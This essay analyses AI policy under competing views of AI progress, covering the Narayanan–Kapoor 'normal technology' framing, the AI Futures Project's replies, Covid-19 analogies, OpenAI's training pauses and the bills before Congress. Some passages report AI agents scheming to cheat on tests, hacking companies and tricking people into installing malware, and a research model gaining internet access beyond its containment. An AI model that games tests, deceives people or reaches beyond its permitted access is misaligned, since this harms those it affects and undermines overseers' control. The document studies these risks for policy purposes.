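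The argument for continuity is partly that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, as the AI Impacts count suggests. A few more years of AI results can hardly change this argument, because they are weak evidence of how often technologies jump. But Grace observes that sharp changes in growth usually coincide with a jump, and reasoning models brought both a faster trend and a one-off gain. A planner should therefore not treat the two as separate surprises, each with its own small probability.

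Their empirical argument is that AI has so far improved fairly smoothly as inputs grew. The 2026 results mostly fit this pattern. Todd estimated from Anthropic's own index that Mythos made about six months of progress in two months, which put it only about four months ahead of the trend. It also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model and so a large increase in inputs. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the bend in its loss curve.

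Anthropic's acceleration is harder to classify. If METR is right that most of it came from AI doing research, the continuity assumption holds only if that AI work counts as an input. Counting it is reasonable, since research effort is on the list of inputs, but this makes the assumption hard to refute, because almost any acceleration could be attributed to more research effort after the fact. To test the assumption, developers would have to agree beforehand how much human work a given amount of AI work equals, and publish the amounts of both.

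In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known version of the conceptual argument for gradual progress. Many well-funded companies are already looking for every profitable improvement, so somebody will probably build a slightly less capable system before anyone builds an extremely capable one. A large jump would require an approach that everyone has neglected. Consistent with this, AI Impacts found fewer jumps in the features that customers pay for. Critics answer that some abilities may appear only past a threshold, and point out that human brains produced science and industry although they are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees.

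The mathematical results give the critics some support. OpenAI's loss fell from model to model, yet the company writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Continuity in a general index therefore gives little warning of a particular ability, and developers may find it only by testing a model that already has it. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the rate since February 2026.

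## How plans for AI differ when it is treated as normal or as a break

Governments have to write rules for AI while researchers still disagree about whether its progress has broken with the past. In April 2025 they received two opposite pieces of advice within two weeks. The first was *AI 2027*, the scenario of self-accelerating progress. The second was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to follow the path of earlier inventions.

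### The argument that AI is normal

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, a category that for them includes major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and that the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to its effects. On this view AI is a continuation of the past, even if it ends up changing most jobs.

Their first premise is that a technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and in adoption, people and firms decide to use them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan adds a last and slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing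 their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work. The gains came once they had rearranged the whole factory around power that could be delivered anywhere in it. That took about forty years and also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

Suppose it takes one year to invent a capability, two to turn it into a dependable product, five for firms to adopt it and twelve for them to reorganise around it, or twenty years in all. If AI made invention ten times as fast, the whole process would still take just over nineteen years.

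Narayanan and Kapoor also think that learning is slower when mistakes cause harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill people.

The third premise of treating AI as normal technology is that benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) concludes from this that people, firms and governments have many chances to steer the effects and need not worry so much about how fast the models improve. If all this is right, the effects will take decades and existing institutions will have time to adapt.

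Evidence on how people use AI gives some support to planners who treat it as normal. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan says the accuracy of AI agents rose steeply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents can both score 70% on a benchmark, but one that always succeeds on the same tasks is much easier to use than one that fails unpredictably on any task, because a firm can give it just the tasks it does well.

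The argument works best for jobs. It works poorly for deliberate harm, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI's unforeseen abilities justified extraordinary restrictions.

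In his July talk Narayanan said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had put a similar caution in a footnote to their guide the year before. He still doubts that recursive self-improvement would transform the economy by itself. A company might announce that a model had built its own successor when the model had only tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. Such a search is very different from replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas improve AI. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

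The qualification limits the framework's use to planners. Its advice holds until a break, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no use in picturing the world after one. They also describe only what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities for the others. A planner needs more than the median outcome, because preparing for a break can be worthwhile even when one is unlikely.

### Resilience and the nuclear analogy

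Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Measures against cyberattacks include paying people who report software flaws and using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids. Measures against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. This is close to general preparedness, because the measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. One precedent is the automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders used them to make software safer, although teenagers managed to shut down leading websites in the early years of the internet.

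The alternative is to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, as governments have tried to do with the bomb. Kapoor and Narayanan think this comparison is misleading. Building a bomb takes enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and a rival state can match the best models within months. Nuclear controls required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Governments had to build that system only once, but they would have to keep tightening controls on AI as it improved, until officials were deciding what researchers could publish. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested nuclear power as a better analogy for accidents with civilian AI. Countries never raced to build reactors the way they raced to build bombs, and public backlash limited the technology's growth in many places.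 AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that comparing AI to weapons raises false hopes about controlling the spread of models.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best point is the one about uranium, but it is weaker for the most capable models, because developers train those on huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. They call export controls on chips a modest measure. They respond that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. They acknowledge that even a few months could help if defenders used the time to repair their systems before attackers got the same tools.

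Resilience has its own weakness, because it requires many people to act. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and small utilities would have to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is not known for doing such things well, and that it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides favour. This is a problem for their claim that existing institutions can adapt. Slow diffusion would give institutions time, but Britain also had time before Covid-19 and did not prepare well enough.

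### A century of progress in ten years

A month before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at the organisation Forethought, argued for nearly the opposite view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by comparing the world's research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year, with the thinking that AI systems can do, which grows far faster. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their leading models. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to about a third each year, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. These factors multiply to about 40, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the combined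 growth at more than thirtyfold a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that people contribute 100 units of research effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI contributes 0.1 units, growing tenfold a year. After two years the total is about 118, and AI's share is easy to overlook. After three years the total is 212, and after four it is more than 1,100. Total effort breaks sharply from its trend, even though human and AI effort each grow at a constant rate.

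The inference from more research effort to faster progress is less certain. Ten times the effort does not produce ten times the discoveries if researchers have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics. The results of 2026 fit that expectation, since AI has settled famous mathematical problems while changing ordinary office work much less. But they also fit Narayanan's view that AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

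Even if technological progress sped up tenfold, people would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 being made in ten years. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought the government would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. On the same scale, less than five months would separate Hiroshima from the first Soviet test. In the four years that actually separated them, American planners mostly extended their wartime methods.

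MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people will be able to ask such capable AI how to deal with some of the problems it causes, but other problems may arrive before anyone has an AI that is both that capable and trustworthy. Slow institutions also need to start preparing early. Governments may agree to share power only while nobody knows who will be ahead, because whoever already controls the strongest AI has little reason to sign. The failure of the Baruch plan in 1946 illustrates this, since one side already had the atomic bomb during the negotiations.

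MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start now on work that takes years. They recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, removing rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI, and designing laws for new issues such as the rights of digital minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, so the first recommendation would serve their aims too. The two pairs disagree mainly about how much harm delay would do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a government that waits to learn a good deal and lose little, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to lose some of its options.

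### Whose adoption matters

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Much of the dispute is about how quickly people are adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where institutions still rely on simple statistical models. A more complex tool, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor instead cite an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors in it used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys evidently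 counted different things, so neither is good evidence of how much doctors rely on AI.

A more serious objection is that most users may not matter. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces are enough to transform the world. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it, without anyone's permission. If they automate their own research, the resulting systems could help remove barriers elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about hospitals and courts has little bearing on these three groups, and their essay leaves out military AI. The scenario still depends on better models overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a shortage of real-world data or a slow regulator, and nobody has yet seen this happen on a large scale.

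The AI Futures Project also questions whether AI must always learn slowly from the real world. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so self-driving cars may have needed decades because today's AI learns inefficiently. If later systems need as few examples as people do, the cycle of practice and correction will shorten. Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the project agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no single moment when everything changes, but they expect a smooth curve that becomes extremely steep.

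The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger whose probability nobody knows. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of AI escaping human control "speculative", meaning that research might show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled out an impact. They think estimates of the risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters differ by orders of magnitude and have no useful set of similar past events to work from.

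The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to reactions to Covid-19 in early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread, while "base-raters" doubted the worst forecasts because rapid change is rare. The growthers were right, but one example chosen after the event proves little, and the project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's comet, when the fears were unfounded. Still, a government that doesn't know how likely a risk is has no reason to act as if the probability were zero.

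*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes many of the same points with another year of evidence, and accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs up to 2035.

### Covid-19 and the hope of learning in time

Governments could learn from each stage of a slow takeoff, but even a slow takeoff would change the economy dramatically. Paul Christiano defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in recent decades.

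In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna lists three advantages of a slow takeoff: institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. She argues that Covid-19 offered all three and that most governments wasted them. They had seen SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice from China and mostly did not build up supplies of tests or protective equipment. In March, people were still dismissing the virus as just like influenza. She concludes that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

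Rohin Shah, whose later safety plan for Google DeepMind relies on approximate continuity, disagreed. He expected the causes of bad behaviour in AI to stay much the same as systems became stronger, so that lessons from weak systems would carry over. The pandemic, by contrast, had raised problems without recent precedent, such as a worldwide shortage of masks. He also pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but fast enough for an AI takeoff lasting years. People can also choose not to deploy a dangerous AI, whereas they cannot stop every new virus from appearing.

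Another commenter replied that governments had failed at familiar problems too, and Shah conceded that novelty did not explain those failures. Krakovna thought the shortage of masks had been predictable. She also thought a slow takeoff should be compared to the years before 2020 rather than the months after the outbreak began.

The British inquiry has since strengthened her case by finding that officials had years of warnings and did little with them. South Korea's experience supports Shah's view, since the country learned quickly from its MERS outbreak. Krakovna herself later noted that governments reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although some imposed travel bans too late to help. Institutions can apparently learn from warnings that resemble earlier ones. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* similarly concludes that a slow takeoff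 is more likely to end well but is not safer in every respect.

One weakness in Shah's point about choice is that companies earn a great deal from deploying AI and fall behind rivals if they hold back. This weakness could not have shown up in the pandemic, because nobody made money by spreading the virus.

### Training pauses and company rules

In September 2026, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* cited reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this a "warning shot".

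OpenAI had already announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It decided that its Astra models might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks and required its strictest security for any work with them. Much of the training stayed on hold until staff could move it to safer systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff moved safety research first.

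Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes a rule the company adopted for future incidents. New monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run. Russell Alexander had wanted something like this for swine flu in 1976. OpenAI has decided in advance what will stop the work, and its staff must justify continuing. The rule still depends on the tools detecting the problem.

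OpenAI paused its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

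These pauses mostly fit the view that AI risk is more of the same. OpenAI stopped after something went wrong, repaired its containment and resumed, much as airlines grounded Boeing's 787 after the battery fires. But the company did conclude that its older rules no longer fitted. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company stopped developing stronger models.

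OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. It covers catastrophic risks but borrows from ordinary international standards for managing risk, much as a planner who expects another flu pandemic like that of 1918 prepares for it with familiar tools.

Many of the people who build AI systems want the option to slow down, which no company has on its own. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford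 of the AI Policy Network, who says the signatories want to be able to slow down later. This suits someone who is unsure whether a break is coming, since the tools would take time to build but require much less sacrifice than a pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project went much further that month, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. That plan makes sense only if a break is likely.

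### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The newsletter Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

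Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It comes closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because its evaluations would reduce uncertainty and most companies could carry on as before. The power to block a model is a precaution in case Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The bill treats AI as a break with the past in assuming that each new model may be dangerous in ways its predecessors were not, but it relies on the kind of approval regulators have long required for new medicines. It also shares Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that harm begins when people use a product, but OpenAI's trouble in September began with a research model inside the company, before any release.

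The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, depends most on treating AI as a break with the past. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Liability is an ordinary legal remedy, but limiting the pace of progress is unusual and would make little sense for a technology whose effects take decades.

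Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it will grow about sixfold in that time. If it doubles every three and a half months, as it did more recently, it will grow about 35-fold. Although the draft's powers are designed for a break with the past, its timetable assumes more of the same. Officials would also have to choose what to limit, and the available metrics, such as prediction error and benchmark scores, give conflicting results.

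People who regard AI as normal suggest quite different laws. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. He would require them to serve customers on equal terms and, if necessary, to split up their businesses, as American lawmakers once regulated the railways that carried coal. Such rules would do little against an AI that escaped control, but they would be useful whether or not the trend holds. A legal commentary in Jotwell concludes from Narayanan and Kapoor's work that laws against catastrophic harm from very advanced AI would be premature now and would probably aim at the wrong targets.

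### Measures that suit both readings

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by three of the people behind *AI 2027* and the two people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They had met to look for near-term disagreements and found few. They agree that nobody has solved how to make AI reliably behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also want governments to watch for a company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

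Because these measures are cheap, people can agree on them without agreeing on the odds. Suppose estimates of the chance of a disastrous break range from 0.1% to 50%. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 2,000 units is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.05%, so everyone in that range should support it. A licensing system that costs 100 units and would avert the same loss is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%, so forecasters in that range would disagree about it.

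The costlier measures can do real damage if the reading behind them is wrong:

| Measure | Reading it assumes | Possible harm if that reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letting anyone download powerful models | Continuation | Nobody can recall a model that proves dangerous |
| Waiting for research to settle the risk | Continuation | The chance to agree on limits may pass |
| Government approval of every advanced model | Break | Large companies gain power, and defenders get new tools late |
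| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Break | Benefits arrive late, and the state keeps control over research |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models as a way to spread defences and prevent monopoly, but admit that this could help to unleash a superintelligence if one were possible. They also think restrictions can make the danger worse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that shocks are more sudden when governments hold a capability back and the restriction then fails, because defenders have missed the small attacks that would have given them practice.

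The AI Futures Project replies that it does not want to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone. It prefers limits on the companies and treaties between countries, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI. That could work if governments enforced the limits fairly, but a licensing office that large companies learned to influence would concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

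### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

Many obvious tests cannot distinguish between the two views. Both sides of the joint statement thought AI might match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028. Both also thought AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. They agreed that in early 2029 AI would not yet be able to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 already cast doubt on that prediction, though people often chose the problems and mathematics does not require laboratories. Because both sides made the prediction, these results don't favour either view.

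Figures on adoption and productivity do not help much either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy fits both slow diffusion and the early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity stays flat or dips while firms reorganise and then rises steeply.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not quite refute the prediction, because giving money to a cause is not exactly acting against one's own interests.

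According to a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This can now be tested, since OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's can send email and make purchases. Researchers would need to have the agents run a varied list of errands several times each in strangers' accounts and count how often they failed.

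The speed of AI research offers a sharper test. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging, the part AI is speeding up, made up about a third of software engineers' work. If AI did that third instantly and helped with nothing else, engineers would finish their work 1.5 times as fast, because two-thirds of it would remain. The same calculation gives a ceiling on the speedup in AI research once someone has measured how much of the work people still do. AI is behaving as a tool if progress stays below that ceiling, but if progress passes it without more computing power, AI has begun to do the parts that Narayanan expects to stay human, such as deciding what to try.

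METR's best guess for Anthropic is already above 1.5, but its range extends below that, and a third is a rough figure for a different job. Companies could make the test much better by publishing how their researchers spend their time and how much computing power each project uses.

According to the joint statement, Kokotajlo and his co-authors also expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it can do almost everything that top human experts can. If they are right, such tests could be unreliable, because years of ordinary results would be weak evidence against a break, and the most informative signs may appear only shortly before one. Their median estimates for when such AI would arrive were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

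Lawmakers could allow for this by deciding in advance what would trigger action, as Neustadt and Fineberg suggested for swine flu vaccinations. A law passed now might set limits on training that take effect only when two independent evaluators find that a company's AI has passed an agreed ceiling for research speed. The law would have to name the evaluators, give them access to internal data and set an expiry date so that a false alarm would cause a delay of a few months.
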